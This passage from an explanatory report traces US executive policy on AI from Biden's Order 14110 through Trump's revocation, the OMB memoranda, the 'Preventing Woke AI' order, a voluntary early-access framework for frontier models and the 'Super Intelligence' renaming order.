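Many Republicans opposed the order from the start. The party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal it, calling it a "dangerous" order that hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the development of AI. Critics also doubted that Biden had the legal power to impose the order's reporting requirements on companies.

Critics of the order made a legal argument about the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the president secure what the military needed from industry. They said Biden had stretched a law about military supply to regulate a mostly civilian technology, and that regulating it was a job for Congress. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI".

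Commerce defended its use of the Act in the proposed rule. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies are building the most capable models, whether the models are reliable, and how well they would withstand an attack. Commerce said the government also has to prepare the defense industry for enemies who use such models.

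This seems a good argument for a survey of the industry. It is weaker for quarterly reports with no end date, especially reports on questions less directly connected to military supply, such as whether a model can copy itself. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

Critics argued that the order would hurt innovation by overregulating a young industry and protecting its dominant companies. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, warned that it would keep new competitors out of the market. On the reporting duty, Commerce's estimates support the order's defenders. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Companies also did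 not need permission to train or release a model.

The critics had a stronger point about the future, because Commerce expected the rule to cover more companies as the technology advanced. Biden had told Commerce to raise the thresholds when needed, but a startup could not be sure it would. The proposed rule also let Commerce ask about other "activities or risks" that raised national security concerns, which could have covered a great deal.

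The charge of left-wing ideology had some basis in the text. Biden wrote that AI policies must be consistent with "my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and cited his earlier order on racial equity. M-24-10 told agencies to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" as well as those that led to unlawful discrimination. Someone who thought the law should forbid discrimination but not require equal outcomes could reasonably object to that.

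Defenders of the order could reply that most of its civil rights provisions directed agencies to apply existing law to AI, for example when landlords use software to screen tenants. The platform's claim about the "development" of AI was weaker, because the order did not specify what political or moral views developers' models should express, although it did define red-teaming to include looking for "discriminatory outputs".

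The platform also promised to repeal the whole order, including parts that had little to do with equity or regulation, such as screening purchases of synthetic DNA and giving researchers access to computing power. Repealing the reporting duty would leave the government more dependent on what companies chose to tell it about dangerous capabilities. The platform's proposed replacement, AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", did not address this dependence.

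Other critics thought the order was too weak. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to the roughly 200 public comments on the draft of M-24-10, describes requests from commenters to remove the exemptions for defense and intelligence. These critics had a strong case, since mistakes in those fields can deprive people of their liberty or their lives. The administration responded by setting separate rules for national security systems in the October 2024 memorandum.

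Those who wanted stricter rules could point out that section 4.2 only required companies to provide information. If a company's tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to report the result and any measures it had taken, but the order did not require it to fix the model or delay its release. Defenders could answer that Biden had gone about as far as existing law allowed, and that the government needed to know what the models could do before it could write sensible limits. When he signed the order, Biden said that Congress still needed to act. Congress did not pass a law requiring these reports, and Commerce did not issue a final rule, so the requirement depended on an order that the next president could revoke.

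## The revocation of January 2025 and the wording of later orders

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Order 14148 revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Order 14110 is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

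Trump gave one set of reasons for revoking every order on the list. He objected to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) programs, to Biden's border policy and to "climate extremism", which he blamed for inflation and overburdening businesses with regulation. He did not mention AI in these reasons or say what he disliked about Biden's AI order. Its equity provisions may have put it on the list, but the Republican platform had already promised to repeal it.

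The revocation is therefore weak evidence that Trump rejected the idea of trustworthy AI. The absence of his own Order 13960 from the list also doesn't show that he endorsed it, because every item on the list dates from Biden's presidency.

Three days later, in Order 14179, Trump gave a reason that did concern AI (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "trustworthy" appears only where he cites the title of Biden's order. He also wrote that Order 14179 "revokes certain existing AI policies", although none of its sections revokes anything.

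Trump's later explanations were harsher. In Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which mainly aims to limit state AI laws, he described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". A White House fact sheet from June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the words "overreaching and harmful". "Paralyze" is a strong word, since Order 14110 let every developer go on training and releasing models. But both texts make clear that regulation had become the official objection, while Order 14148 does not.

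### What happened to the work done under Biden's order

Revoking Order 14110 did not withdraw what agencies had done under it, so Trump ordered two reviews. Order 14148 directed the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review actions taken under any of the 78 orders and memoranda it revoked, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions "as appropriate". Order 14179, which covered only AI, directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to look for actions that might be obstacles to AI dominance. Agencies could keep safeguards that were not obstacles, but had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions that were, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

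Companies no longer had to report on their largest models, but Trump reported in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. That emergency was declared in a 2015 order, which Biden's order had amended.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. The new name omitted "safety", but the center was still supposed to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

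For agencies, the most important document was M-24-10, the OMB memorandum that set binding safeguards for their AI. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise it and M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI. OMB replaced both on April 3, 2025, about ten days late, with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

Brookings read the new memoranda as a sign of continuity, and much supports that reading. Agencies kept their Chief AI Officers and their inventories. OMB merged rights-affecting and safety-affecting AI into one "high-impact" category but kept the "principal basis" test. It also kept most of the safeguards, including testing, impact assessments and appeals, and agencies still had to stop using noncompliant AI unless they got a waiver.

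The benefits agency's fraud detector would probably have counted as high-impact, but the pensioner would have lost some protection. OMB dropped the requirement to find and reduce disparities between groups, so the agency no longer had to compare the software's accuracy for older and younger claimants. OMB also dropped the requirement to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. The pensioner could still appeal, but an appeal would be less useful if she didn't know that software had flagged her.

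The deadline also moved from December 1, 2024, to April 3, 2026, so an agency that had missed Biden's deadline could keep using its software for another year.

Congress required some of the continuity. It had told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and to require inventories, so OMB could not simply withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. The safeguards that Congress had not asked for are better evidence of what the administration wanted. OMB kept the duty to stop using noncompliant AI but cut the duties on disparities and notice.

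Brookings therefore seems right about most of what agencies had to do. Its reading does not hold for AI policy as a whole, because the legal duty to report for companies training the largest models ended in January 2025.

### "Trustworthy AI" in the order against "woke AI"

Trump used the word "trustworthy" again on July 23, 2025, in Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). He presented the order as "building on" Order 13960 and declared it US policy "to promote the innovation and use of trustworthy AI". To advance that policy, agencies may buy only large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

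- Truth-seeking: a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

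The order applies to more agencies than Order 13960 does, since it includes the Defense Department and independent regulators, although OMB could make exceptions for national security systems. But it applies to less AI, because it covers only language models. That excludes the fraud detector, which scores claims. Two of Trump's three examples of "woke" AI are arguably excluded too, because they concern models that generate images. He left OMB to say when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

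The neutrality test is also less strict than it appears. Trump told OMB to let vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing information such as the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) or evaluation results. A vendor might therefore be able to sell a model with a political slant if it disclosed the slant. If a vendor broke the contract and failed to fix the problem, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

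OMB's guidance was due on November 20, 2025, and came out on December 11 as M-26-04, with "public trust" in its title. Agencies had to obtain at least four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violated the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. OMB did not set a minimum score for models, so agencies had to judge truthfulness and neutrality largely from documents.

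Trump could reasonably call this order an extension of his 2020 order. Order 13960 requires agencies' AI to be accurate, reliable and effective, and for a system that answers questions, accuracy largely means telling the truth. A model that draws the Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex, as one of his examples did, is inaccurate whatever its developer's motives. Both orders also deal with the government's own AI. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what models do in the private market.

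But most of the 2020 principles are about how an agency runs its AI: whether staff understand it, keep records, monitor it and answer for the results. If the benefits agency bought a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, the chatbot could be truthful and politically neutral and still leak their data or leave them with nobody to complain to. Order 14319 adds no safeguards against either problem.

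The neutrality principle also names only one ideology, DEI, which the order defines broadly. In AI, the definition includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Under NIST's account of fairness, developers should look for bias that arises even when no one is prejudiced, so a vendor that followed NIST closely might worry about failing Trump's test. The order's two principles can also conflict, for example when a user asks what research has found about unconscious bias in hiring. A truthful answer has to discuss the concept, and the order does not make clear how much discussion counts as incorporating it.

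Truth-seeking reasonably extends the 2020 order's principle on accuracy. Ideological neutrality is a new requirement under an old name, since none of the nine principles concerns a model's political slant. Trump did not withdraw those principles, so most agencies that buy a chatbot have to follow both orders.

### Early access to frontier models

Trump returned to the subject of the most capable models on June 2, 2026, with Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, but acknowledged that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. He gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The framework is a different approach to some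 of the same problems that Biden's reporting duty addressed.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Which models? | Mainly those that took more than a set amount of computing power to train | Those with advanced cyber capabilities, as the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests |
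| What does the government get? | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When? | From the planning stage onward | For up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners" |
| Which risks? | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, among others | Mainly cyberattacks |

Trump's approach has some advantages. Capability is closer to the government's concerns than computing power is, and officials who can test a model don't have to take the developer's word for the results. Because the framework is voluntary, Trump also avoided the argument over whether Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act.

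Developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to this weakness and adds that the criteria might be too narrow or the review too short. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons might not qualify. The CRS analysis also describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

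It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Trump specified that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that his administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may not feel free to refuse. The government finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, while noting that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

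Order 14409 does not use the word "trustworthy", though it twice uses "trusted" to describe the partners who get early access. Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls for AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". His first AI order, in 2019, used the phrase "reliable, robust, and trustworthy". The change may mean little, because the two texts have different purposes and probably different drafters. But "steerable" and "controllable" are more specific than "trustworthy", and they suit officials who worry about whether a system will do what they tell it.

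### "Super Intelligence" and the status of Order 13960

On September 29, 2026, Trump issued *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley identifies it as Order 14434 in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

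In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump's order sets no such threshold. It defines Super Intelligence as anything that meets the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the term includes systems such as fraud detectors. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate.

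The order could still lead to a change in the law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to send him draft legislation defining Super Intelligence and possibly changing the statutory definition of AI. There was no public sign of the draft in early December, but Trump may have received it privately, since it was due to him rather than to Congress.

Agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly, partly because the order sets no deadline. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site on October 2, in *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the change. By October 29 the site had become "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old term in legal language and historical records,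 according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026).

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials had mostly complied by December 6, but that both terms were still in use. A State Department page called one program its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Lieu predicted that Congress would also keep using the term, except for models close to real superintelligence.

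According to Wiley, NIST is updating its communications to include the new term. This could eventually change "trustworthy AI" to "trustworthy SI". Existing government documents do not change, so Order 13960 keeps "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Trump relied on the order in July 2025, and there is no sign that he has revoked it since. As of December 2026, its nine principles still appear to bind the agencies it covers.
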